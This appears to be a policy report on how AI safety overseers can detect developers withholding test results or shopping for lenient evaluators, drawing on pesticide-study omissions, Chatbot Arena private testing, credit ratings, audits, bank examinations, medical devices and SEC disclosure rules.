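After ten runs, a reported pass is almost no evidence that a model is safe. Even with three runs, an overseer that has an approval threshold of 0.7 and believes it is seeing a single run would approve all 1,656 models that passed at least once, including 657 unsafe ones. If it saw all three results, it would approve only the 756 models that passed every time, which are 96% likely to be safe. Of those, 27 are unsafe. It would reject the 432 that passed twice, which are 56% likely to be safe, and the 468 that passed once, which are 6% likely to be safe.

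These figures assume that luck in one run is independent of luck in the next. If a model always gave the same answers, repeating the test would give the developer no new results to choose from. But a model's answers to the same prompt often vary, and a developer can also change the prompts, the settings or the model between runs. The real effect is probably between zero and the figures in the table.

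Counting the reports a developer hands over isn't enough to detect withheld results, because the developer can supply the expected number and still pick the most favourable ones. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The experiment separated the effect of choosing favourable evidence from the effect of showing less evidence, and the results suggest that choosing matters more.

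Overseers might respond by insisting on seeing every run, but this can leave them worse off. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models a tester and a decision-maker with a higher safety standard, and finds that both are sometimes better off when testing is hidden than when it is observable. One plausible reason is that a tester whose results are all visible may stop testing as soon as the results look good enough. An overseer can limit this by agreeing on the number of runs with the developer in advance.

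### Pesticide studies that reached American regulators but not European ones

The best figures on this kind of withholding come from pesticides. Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, looked at studies of whether a chemical harms the developing brain. In these studies, a laboratory doses female rats during pregnancy and nursing, then examines their offspring's brains and behaviour. EU law doesn't require such a study for every pesticide, but a company that has done one must include it in its application or justify leaving it out.

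Mie and Rudén drew mostly on four published collections to list the studies that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had received. They kept the 35 full-scale studies of farm pesticides for which they could also find an EU application file. They looked for each study in the most recent EU file. If it wasn't there, they searched assessment reports and consultation records to see whether the authorities had obtained it another way.

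The EU files included 26 of the studies and omitted nine (26%), without a justification for any of the nine.

| Pesticide | Date of study | Date of EU file that omitted it | How EU authorities learned of it | Effect on EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | 2005, repeated 2007 | 2016 | Austria asked for it, 2016–18 | Lower safe limits |
| Buprofezin | About 2002 | 2020 | From the researchers, 2022 | Unknown |
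| Ethoprophos | 2004 | 2016 | The EU's food safety agency noticed the gap, 2017 | Helped to end approval |
| Fenamidone | 2005 | 2013 | From the researchers, 2022 | Potential |
| Fenamiphos | 2004 | 2016 | From the researchers, 2018 | None |
| Fluazinam | 2005 | 2016 | Unclear, by 2021 | Potential |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | 2001 | 2020 | From the researchers, 2022 | Potential |
| Pymetrozine | 2003 | 2012 | Unclear, about 2017 | Stricter hazard label |
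| Pyridaben | 2007 | 2020 | From the researchers, 2022 | Potential |

Seven of the nine studies had an actual or potential effect on regulation. Three had already affected it. Mie and Rudén counted the other four under a lenient test, which required only that the results could plausibly change a safe limit or a hazard classification.

Except for ethoprophos, whose study EU authorities had already seen once, roughly 10 to 21 years passed between a study and the authorities learning of it. In 2017 and 2018, for example, surveys of 24 sites at playgrounds near Italian orchards and vineyards found fluazinam at seven sites in spring and twelve in summer. Italian authorities had to judge whether this was safe for children, but they did not have a brain-development study that the manufacturer had held since 2005.

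In five of the nine cases, the EU authorities learned of the study from two academics who had compared mostly public lists. The authorities could have made the same comparison with little effort.

In the ethoprophos case, both regulators had the study but interpreted it differently. EU authorities evaluated it in April 2005 and reported no behavioural effects in the offspring. An evaluation for the EPA three months earlier had found such effects at every dose. The EU approved ethoprophos in 2007 based on its own reading, and changed its mind only after Mie and Rudén sent it the American evaluation in 2017. Overseers should therefore exchange their interpretations as well as the studies. Companies' laboratories can also interpret results in the company's favour. Mie and Rudén could compare the highest dose that the laboratory considered harmless to the offspring with the regulators' figure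 in six cases, and the regulators' figure was lower in four of them.

#### How the companies responded

Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* says that the company always complied with the law and that none of its three studies would have affected the EU's assessment. It says that two of them, on ethoprophos and fenamiphos, were unfinished when Bayer first applied for approval, and that Bayer passed them on when it sold the products to AMVAC in 2010. It also says that Bayer told EU authorities about the fenamidone study.

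Unfinished studies could reasonably explain omissions from the original applications, but Mie and Rudén counted omissions from the later renewal files, when all the studies were years old. AMVAC submitted two of those files, so Bayer may not be to blame for their omissions. Mie and Rudén acknowledge that when one company pays for a study and another applies for approval, they can't tell which company failed to pass it on. On substance, the EU's review of fenamiphos supports Bayer, but its review of ethoprophos doesn't.

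Syngenta said it had done its abamectin studies for its American application and that the EU didn't require them at the time, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*. The company also said the studies contained no new toxicological information, which is hard to accept because the EU later based its lower limits for abamectin on them. Nissan Chemical said it gave the EU its pyridaben study in February 2023, five months after Mie and Rudén reported it.

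The European Commission considers that Bayer and Syngenta broke their legal obligations, according to Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection*. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the EU of new studies before they begin, but this rule doesn't reveal older studies. Penalties might help, although Dye (2017) finds in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* that heavier damages can make a seller disclose less often.

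#### What 9 out of 35 can tell other overseers

With only 35 studies, the true rate of omission could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 42%, even if the sample were random. It wasn't, because it covered one type of study that the EU doesn't always require, and companies may be more likely to omit optional studies. But Mie and Rudén could not find studies that a company had kept from both regulators, so the total amount of withholding could be higher.

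The count also doesn't show why companies omitted the studies. Mie and Rudén did not compare the results of the nine omitted studies with those of the 26 in the files, so their figures don't show whether companies were more likely to omit unfavorable results. AI overseers shouldn't treat the 26% omission rate as a forecast for their own field. But the study shows that a clear legal duty to hand over every result can fail for years if nobody checks.

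#### The glyphosate study that started the search

Mie and Rudén began counting after coming across the case of a 2001 study of glyphosate-trimesium, a form of the weedkiller glyphosate, which they describe in *What you don't know can still hurt you* (2022). Fourteen days after birth, rats at the two highest doses were 45% to 72% less active than untreated ones. The laboratory dismissed this as incidental, but the EPA disagreed in 2005 and set the highest harmless dose for the offspring at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The EU was then basing its safe limit for the same chemical on a dose of 21 milligrams per kilogram per day.

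The study never appeared in an EU application, and the EU's food safety agency learned of it only in March 2022. By then, glyphosate-trimesium appeared to be off the European market, but other forms of glyphosate were up for renewal. Glyphosate-trimesium splits into glyphosate and trimesium in the body, and either part, or the two together, could have caused the effect. Mie and Rudén argue that the regulator should have been able to decide whether the study mattered for the other forms.

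An AI developer may likewise have a worrying result for one version of a model and apply for approval of a closely related one. An overseer that asks only about the version under review would not learn of that result.

### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

The clearest AI example of hidden runs comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by scores calculated from visitors' votes. Visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Developers advertise high scores.

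*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test many unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers collected about 5,800 of the site's contests between anonymous models from January to March 2025, including the models' answers to questions about their identity, and traced the unreleased models to their developers. Meta had tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

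How much a developer gains from this is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulations don't agree closely. One summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while a more detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

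The site's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, and that the difference between the identical copies was within the normal margin of error. They estimated that a developer that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. They added that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

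Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on public trust in its scores. By a rough calculation, the gain from luck is between the two sides' figures. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. A gain of that size is enough to pass several competitors, though it would shrink with more votes.

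New votes correct for luck, but they don't help if the developer releases a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model listed there was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly available version for comparison.

The site has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, it began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had first tested the model anonymously, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The label stays until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a rule that developers who want a score published before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release.

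Arena's more recent policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants in private and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. The policy includes neither rule, so readers of the leaderboard still can't tell how many variants a developer tested to get a score.

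Safety overseers can check whether a pass was lucky by running the test again themselves. Suppose an overseer knows that a reported pass was the best of three runs, and so puts the chance that the model is safe at 60%. A pass on one new run would raise that chance to 82%, and a fail would lower it to 18%.

### How overseers can cross-check what they received

Overseers can look for withheld results in five steps.

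1. **Exchange lists of tests.** Each overseer lists every test result it has received and every test it has run. A disclosure record already holds most of the details, so an entry only has to add the subject of the test, the number of runs and the name of whoever ran it. It doesn't need the result, so overseers bound by confidentiality can often still take part.
2. **Ask the developer for its own list.** This should include abandoned tests, repeated runs and the number of variants tested. A senior employee should sign it, so that an omission is a false statement by a named person.
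3. **Match the lists by model version.** Overseers should set aside tests of closely related versions for a separate check, because the results may still apply.
4. **Ask about every gap.** If one overseer has a result that another lacks, the second should ask the developer for it and set a deadline. After the deadline, it should assume that the result is bad.
5. **Check the developer's list against records it doesn't control.** These include other overseers' access logs, private evaluators' contracts and invoices, leaderboards and published research.

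Developers will often have an explanation for a gap, and some explanations will be good. The overseer can check most of them.

| Developer's explanation | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|
| It never ran the test | Ask the other overseer for the date and version in its records |
| The result adds nothing new | Ask for it anyway, and decide independently |
| The test was on another version | Ask what changed, and repeat the test on the current version |
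| The result is confidential | Ask to see it on the same terms as the overseer that has it |
| It abandoned the test | Ask for the partial results and the reason for stopping |
| Another company now supplies the model | Ask both companies |

According to the public record, for example, American bodies had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, while Britain's AI Security Institute did not and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing the older Mythos 5. If they had all exchanged lists, the British and European testers would have seen entries for a version they lacked. They could then have asked Anthropic for the American results, or at least for the dates and subjects of the tests.

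The fifth step is harder for AI than for pesticides. Laboratories that test pesticides for regulators must keep lists of their ongoing and completed studies, and government inspectors can ask to see these lists. Mie and Rudén propose comparing them with companies' applications. AI developers run many tests on their own computers, and no inspector collects a list of those tests. An evaluator with access to a developer's internal systems could do part of this job. For example, METR's six staff with such access at Anthropic might be able to compare the company's list of tests with its internal logs, if their agreement allows it.

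Overseers can also estimate how many tests none of them has seen, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one overseer has 30 results, another has 25, and 20 appear on both lists. The second overseer has seen two thirds of the first one's results. If it has also seen two thirds of all results, there are about 37 or 38 in total. The combined list has only 35, so two or three are probably missing. This is likely an underestimate, because a developer that hides a bad result from one overseer will often hide it from the other too.

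## Weigh the evidence of forum shopping in other regulated industries

Overseers that exchange lists of tests can catch a developer that showed them different results, but they can do much less about one that avoids the strict overseers altogether. AI oversight is too new to show how common such avoidance is. Firms in several older industries, however, have for decades chosen who evaluates them, and researchers have tried to measure what those firms gain.

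The effect of forum shopping is hard to measure because when a firm picks one of three judges, researchers usually can't find out what the other two would have decided.

### When a firm prefers a strict judge

Forum shopping doesn't always lead to the most lenient judge. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies sponsors who must persuade users that an idea is worth adopting and who pick a certifier to vouch for it. These sponsors include authors, securities issuers and backers of technical standards. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the sponsor's interests compared with the quality users get.

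A simplified version shows how the sponsor chooses a certifier. Suppose products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only a certifier can find out a product's score. Each certifier endorses every product above its own publicly known cut-off. Users adopt an endorsed product if the products that certifier endorses have a high enough average score. With a cut-off of 20, for example, the average is 60.

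| Average score that users require | Lowest cut-off that convinces them | Chance of endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No certifier needed | Does not apply |
| 60 | 20 | 80% |
| 75 | 50 | 50% |
| 90 | 80 | 20% |

Users who require an average of 75 ignore a certifier with a cut-off of 20, so the sponsor needs one with a cut-off of at least 50. It has no reason to choose a stricter one, because a cut-off of 80 would reduce its chance of endorsement to 20%, and users would already adopt the product after an endorsement from a certifier with a cut-off of 50. The sponsor therefore wants the most lenient certifier that users still believe, much as the developer in Caillaud and Tirole's model wants the friendliest credible overseer.

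The sponsor can also make its product more attractive, for instance by charging less for a licence. If this lowers the average that users require from 75 to 60, the sponsor can move to a friendlier certifier and raise its chance of endorsement to 80%. A sponsor with few certifiers to choose from must make larger concessions than it would like, according to the working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*.

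In that version, regulation can't improve on the sponsor's choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and partial regulation makes society worse off when a standard is attractive. These results are a poor guide to AI policy, because a dangerous AI model can harm people who never chose to use it.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, tested the theory on bodies that set technical standards. As predicted, the bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions and attracted better standards. This complicates most research on forum shopping, because if strong products go to lenient judges and weak ones need strict judges, a lenient judge's approvals may turn out well even though it checks very little.

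The theory also assumes that users know which certifier endorsed a product. If they don't, or if the law treats every certifier's approval as equal, the sponsor will probably choose the easiest certifier.

### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks bought ratings for *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or bonds divided into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, so the top one can get the highest rating, AAA, even if the bundle contains risky loans.

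Skreta and Veldkamp used a 2009 model to argue that shopping can inflate ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose a security deserves a score of 70, and each agency independently gives it 60, 70 or 80 with equal probability, for an average of 70. If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes the higher score, the published scores average 74.4. With three agencies, they average 76.7. For a simpler security, where the scores are 65, 70 or 75, choosing the best of three adds only 3.3 points. Issuers of complex securities therefore have the most to gain from shopping.

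Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked. But before the reforms that followed the crisis, an issuer could pay a small fee to keep an unwanted rating secret, as Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) explain in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*

If shopping is common, a security with only one rating should look suspicious, because other agencies may have refused to give it the rating the issuer wanted. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) tested this on 30,499 tranches that banks had packaged into 534 CDOs. After accounting for the year of issue and the type of security, it found that agencies were 6.1 percentage points more likely to downgrade tranches with only one rating. Among tranches first rated AAA, the difference was 13.8 points.

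The raw figures show the opposite pattern. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 13% of tranches with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. Only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that securities that were harder to rate may have needed more ratings. That is plausible, but it means their result depends on how well they adjusted for those differences.

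Smaller but more direct evidence comes from ratings by S&P, one of the two largest agencies. Its model assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, which made CDOs of corporate debt look safer. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, 14 of the 18 had ratings from S&P alone. An analyst at Nomura Securities concluded that the issuers had probably shopped for the lenient model.

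Griffin and colleagues reached a different result when they studied 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. They compared deals rated by only one of the two largest agencies, Moody's and S&P, with deals rated by both.

| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they followed | Securities inside CDOs | CDOs themselves |
| Outcomes up to | January 2008 | June 2010 |
| Share with one rating | About 6% | About 11% |
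| How those with one rating did | Worse, after adjustment | Better |

Investors demanded yields about 0.05 percentage points higher on AAA tranches from deals with one rating than on those from deals with two. On a typical deal, a second rating was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer and cost about $500,000. But the odds of an "event of default", such as a missed interest payment, were 0.28 times as high for deals with one rating as for deals with two, or 0.37 times after Griffin and colleagues also accounted for the yields.

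Griffin and colleagues' data suit the question better, since they follow the CDOs through the worst of the crisis. But issuers chose how many ratings to buy, and they may have bought a second mainly for doubtful deals, because obviously sound ones didn't need it. In that case, having two ratings would correlate with bad results without causing them. The higher yields on deals with one rating count against this explanation, because investors evidently didn't think those deals were safer.

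#### Agencies that bend

Griffin and colleagues favor *catering* as the explanation, in which an agency relaxes its own standards to keep a client. They collected the assumptions that Moody's and S&P each made about the same 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would be correlated differed by 57%. Yet when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one rated it AAA, the other did too for 96% of these tranches by value.

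The agencies narrowed the gap by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed a deal to have 10% more AAA debt than S&P's model did, S&P typically allowed 7% more than its own model supported. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's adjusted its result by 3.5%.

This pattern doesn't prove that either agency copied the other. If both approve the same tranche, the one with the stricter model has to adjust its result upward, and it might have good reasons that its model doesn't capture. Good reasons should have led to better results, but the agencies later made larger downgrades to the deals that had received larger upward adjustments. The agency that had originally seen more risk in a deal also tended to downgrade it further.

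When judges cater to firms, they do so because the firms can go elsewhere. Forum shopping can therefore lower standards even when no firm switches, and counting the firms that changed judges would miss most of the effect.

### Company audits

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. An unfavourable opinion often warns that the company may not survive. Accountants use the term *opinion shopping* when managers dismiss an auditor to avoid an unfavourable opinion.

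Early American research compared the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one. The new opinions were generally no more favorable, so researchers concluded that opinion shopping didn't work. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) used British data to estimate what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditor.

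Suppose a struggling company has a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 45% chance if it switches. Switching reduces its risk by 15 percentage points, but a before-and-after comparison might show no improvement because the company could still get an unfavourable opinion.

In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998, with 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. Lennox first estimated how a company's previous opinion, finances and choice of auditor affected its next opinion, then calculated each company's probability of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched. Companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when switching appeared to lower that probability. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or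 about 140.

These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others. Lennox offers three explanations: a company that waits can judge more accurately what its current auditor will conclude, it has longer to find a compliant replacement, and the replacement has less time to find problems. The data don't show which of these accounts for the timing.

Companies' audit committees, which are supposed to protect the integrity of the audit, were more likely to disapprove of auditor dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. Their independent members were then more likely to leave, perhaps in protest or because managers pushed them out.

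The main weakness is that nobody sees the opinion a company would have received from the other auditor, so Lennox had to estimate it from facts such as profits, debts and size. Managers might know that their company's finances are improving before the figures show it, and might change auditors for an unrelated reason. The new auditor's favourable opinion would then be deserved, but Lennox's method could count the change as shopping.

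Later research generally supports Lennox. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) used the same method on many years of Spanish data in *Opinion-shopping* and found that companies successfully shopped between audit firms. They did not find shopping between partners within a firm, although earlier research in China had, so results from one market may not hold in another.

Competition between audit firms seems to increase opinion shopping, according to The Trusted Professional's *More Competition Between Audit Firms Means More Opinion Shopping by Clients*. It is also more common when investors are enthusiastic, according to the American Accounting Association's summary of *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping*. That research concerns opinions on companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to keep their accounts accurate.

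### Bank examiners who take turns

Banking offers the clearest measure of how much regulators differ, because American law has state and federal examiners take turns examining the same state-chartered banks. Each bank is examined every 12 or 18 months, and both regulators use the CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the two groups. The bank can't choose who comes next, so a difference between the ratings can't arise because weak banks picked lenient examiners. The main sample covered banks with assets under $10 billion and ratings of 3 or better from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

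The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse asset quality under federal examiners. This suggests that a strict examiner changes what a bank admits as well as its rating.

Agarwal and colleagues found that banks with relatively lenient state regulators were more likely to get into severe trouble later. At least some of the leniency was therefore probably a mistake, which the difference in ratings alone couldn't show. But weak local economies could explain part of the link, because state regulators may be gentler where the economy is weak, and banks in those places are more likely to fail anyway.

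Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and funding. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the theory that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them.

The study measures what a bank could gain from choosing its examiner. It can't measure how often banks do so, because the comparison is fair only if examiners rotate, and that rotation prevents banks from choosing.

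### Medical devices in Europe

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a high-risk medical device. The European Union gives this job to organisations called notified bodies, as Cohen (2012) explains in *Notified bodies*. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body. Since approval from any of them lets a manufacturer sell throughout the EU, Lerner and Tirole's reasoning suggests that a manufacturer should look for the most lenient one.

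In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tried this with a fictitious hip replacement. They based its design on an implant its manufacturer had recalled over safety problems and approached 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the design. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that one representative claimed to be on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and that the fee depended on whether the device passed.

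The investigation showed that a manufacturer could find a lenient notified body, but not how many were lenient. EPHA's *New scandal over medical devices* notes that the journalists were selective about which bodies they approached. The approvals were also provisional, so a full review might still have stopped the device.

Real cases suggest the same. BMJ (2012), a submission to a British parliamentary committee, lists devices that the EU approved and the FDA rejected, including the PIP breast implant and the ASR hip, which both later failed in large numbers of patients. But the list doesn't show how many useful devices Americans had to wait for. It also compares the FDA with the European system as a whole, so it isn't evidence that manufacturers picked one notified body over another.

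Six years later, according to Medical Brief, journalists on the Implant Files, an international investigation, reported that manufacturers could still shop around for approval without declaring earlier refusals. If a second notified body doesn't know that the first refused, it can't ask why, and researchers can't count undeclared refusals.

### Evidence on the order of verdicts is thin

None of this research tests Khantadze and colleagues' prediction that a firm gains by going to the most lenient judge first. Drug approval is the closest case, because companies choose where to apply first and regulators in different countries judge the same drugs.

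In *Review times for new drugs and submission delays*, Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues (2026) followed drugs that the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved between 2014 and 2018. They tracked the companies' applications to five regulators through 2022. The figures below come from an account of the paper by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

| Regulator | Share of drugs for which it received the first application | Median delay after the first application |
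|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 0 months |
| European Union | 27% | 0.6 months |
| Canada | 1% | 7.9 months |
| Japan | 7% | 9.6 months |
| Australia | None | 18.5 months |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because companies sometimes applied to two regulators on the same day. *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a separate analysis of approvals from 2015 to 2024, which also found that most companies applied to the FDA first.

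The order is clear, but it may have nothing to do with leniency. The United States is the largest and most profitable market for drugs, so a company would want to start there even if the FDA were the strictest regulator in the world. Papanicolas and colleagues examined whether delays were associated with disease area, therapeutic value, market size, launch price and a drug's status as a treatment for a rare disease. They did not test whether companies responded to differences in how readily regulators approve drugs, and they describe the reasons for companies' timing as poorly understood.

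Companies typically apply to the American and European regulators less than three weeks apart, so the two reviews overlap almost completely. Applications reach Australia later, and the FDA usually decides within about a year, so Australian reviewers would often know its verdict before they received an application. Australia is therefore a better place to look for evidence of whether one regulator's approval sways another's.

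The American and European regulators also rarely disagree. In their joint study of 107 applications from 2014 to 2016, they reached the same initial decision 91% of the time, according to Citeline's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions*. If they agree because their thresholds are similar, a company would gain little from choosing which regulator to apply to first. But they could also agree because most applications were easy to judge. The regulators were also in effect assessing themselves.

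When the drug regulators disagreed, it was mainly because they reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked or because companies had submitted different clinical data to each of them. The differences in data could reflect selective disclosure, but they could also be innocent, since a company that applies later may have newer results. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know what data the company had on the date of each application.

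The best evidence that firms use one judge to influence another comes from credit ratings. Griffin and colleagues report that S&P and Moody's didn't discuss their ratings with each other, but a banker could choose to tell one agency about the other's preliminary view. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the financial crisis about refusing a questionable deal, after which the banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings they wanted. These practices resemble the flexible order in Khantadze and colleagues' model, but the evidence is testimony about how the business worked, and nobody has measured how much bankers gained.

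### What carries over to AI overseers

Developers don't fund or formally appoint most AI overseers, so the banking study is the most relevant. Its examiners were public officials who rated the same banks on the same scale, yet one group was much more lenient. Both causes that Agarwal and colleagues found could also affect state testing institutes. A government with a leading developer in its territory has more to lose by obstructing that developer's models, and some institutes have far more technical staff than others. Overseers should expect their thresholds to differ even if they adopt the same written standard.

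They could also copy the study's design. The British and American institutes already test some models together, and each could record its own verdict on every shared model before discussing it with the other. The differences would show which institute is more lenient and by how much, which is needed to estimate how much a developer gains by choosing who sees its results first. This would take time, because the two institutes have published only a handful of joint evaluations.

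Skreta and Veldkamp's argument doesn't depend on fees, so it can apply to AI overseers too. Experts disagree about AI models at least as much as rating agencies disagreed about CDOs, and a developer would benefit from publishing only the most favourable of several verdicts, if it could suppress the others. A developer can't easily suppress the findings of a state institute that publishes them itself, though it can keep the institute from testing the model at all. It can suppress a private evaluator's findings more easily if the contract lets it veto publication.

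The evidence about paid judges applies more directly to the external auditors that American developers have promised to hire, and to the audits that Illinois will require. Lennox's results suggest that other overseers should ask questions when a developer replaces its auditor shortly before a verdict is due. Griffin and colleagues' results suggest that they should also compare an auditor's verdict with the auditor's own test results, especially if a more lenient competitor has already reported.

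It's less clear whether access to models can corrupt an unpaid overseer as fees can corrupt a paid one. A voluntary tester that loses access has little left to do, so it has some reason to avoid upsetting developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has published unfavourable findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while depending on both companies' cooperation, which is mildly reassuring. But that evidence covers only two developers and a few reports, and none of the studies from other industries measures this kind of pressure.

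The findings on medical devices currently apply least to frontier AI, because no American or European law on frontier models requires a developer to get a certificate from any one of several competing bodies before release. That could change if governments agreed to recognise each other's approvals to spare developers repeated testing. A developer would then need only one approval, and could get it from whichever country was easiest to satisfy.

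## Compare the disclosure rules other industries have tried

Regulators of finance, medicine and food safety have all tried to stop firms from choosing what each reviewer sees or hiding what an earlier reviewer decided. Some rules require that every reviewer get the same evidence at the same time. Others require firms to declare earlier applications or to register a study before it begins. Few of these rules have a clear record of success or failure, partly because the results, refusals and tests that firms hide are hard to count.

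### Equal access for rating agencies

Before the financial crisis, a bank that arranged a CDO or similar security gave data about it to the one or two rating agencies the bank had hired. Other agencies usually lacked the information to publish their own ratings. In June 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American rating agencies, proposed opening this data to outsiders, including academics. Most of the 38 letters it received described serious legal or practical problems, according to the SEC's *Re-Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009). The SEC then restricted the data to rating agencies registered with it.

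The result was an amendment to Rule 17g-5, which agencies have had to follow since June 2010. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) explains how it works:

1. The hired agency lists every deal it is currently rating on a password-protected website, with the type of security, the issuer and the date it started work.
2. The bank promises the agency in writing that it will run a second website and post there everything it gives the agency, at the same time as it gives it.
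3. Any other registered agency can use both sites after certifying to the SEC that it wants the data only for ratings and will produce a minimum number of them.
4. The bank keeps posting for as long as the hired agency monitors the security.

The SEC enforces the bank's duty by barring a rating agency from rating the security unless the bank promises to share its data with the other agencies. All the agencies get the same data at the same time, which provides content parity. Timing parity is only half met, because no agency has to wait for the others before publishing a rating.

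The SEC (2009) gave two reasons in its final rule to expect better ratings. Investors would see opinions from agencies that the bank had not paid. A hired agency could also resist pressure from the bank more easily, because a rival with the same data could expose an inflated rating.

Two rating agencies warned that the rule might backfire. Moody's thought banks would look for the agency that demanded the least information. Japan Credit Rating Agency thought rivals would use the data to offer the bank a more generous preliminary rating and take over the job. The SEC conceded that more agencies would give banks more choice, but argued that published rating histories would reveal which agencies were too lenient. It also pointed out that some agencies are paid by investors, so they have no reason to please banks.

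#### Nobody has published a count of how often agencies used it

A rating agency that looks up ten or more securities in a year must rate at least a tenth of them, and its next certificate must state how many it looked up and how many it rated. The SEC should therefore hold at least a partial count. But it does not publish the certificates, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* from 2024.

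The public evidence suggests that agencies have rarely, if ever, used the data. In a 2026 petition to the SEC, three trade groups, CREFC, MBA and SIFMA, wrote that they knew of no unsolicited rating issued since the rule took effect. They represent firms that want to stop posting data, so they have a reason to call the rule useless, but a single counterexample would have embarrassed them. The SEC staff's *2017 Annual Report on NRSROs* (NRSROs are registered rating agencies) describes several commentaries in which agencies gave their views on securities or on each other's methods, but its discussion of transparency gives no example of an unsolicited rating.

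The SEC has had doubts too. In *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation*, the agency's head of credit ratings, Kane (2020), said the Commission had told staff to evaluate the programme after hearing that it was not meeting its goals.

One likely reason for the lack of use is that an agency has to put analysts on an unsolicited rating without being paid, and it may annoy a bank that could have hired it next time. The certificate also lets agencies use the data only for ratings. Kane asked whether they should be able to use it for commentaries, which are cheaper to produce.

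Rating agencies do study other firms' securities when they can publish what they like. In November 2016, issuers of several kinds of security had to start publicly filing data on individual loans. By May 2017, Moody's had used such data to compare the car loans behind two large issuers' securities, and by September, DBRS, a smaller agency, had launched a monthly report based on it. This suggests that agencies stayed away from the Rule 17g-5 websites because of the restrictions and the lack of payment, rather than a lack of interest.

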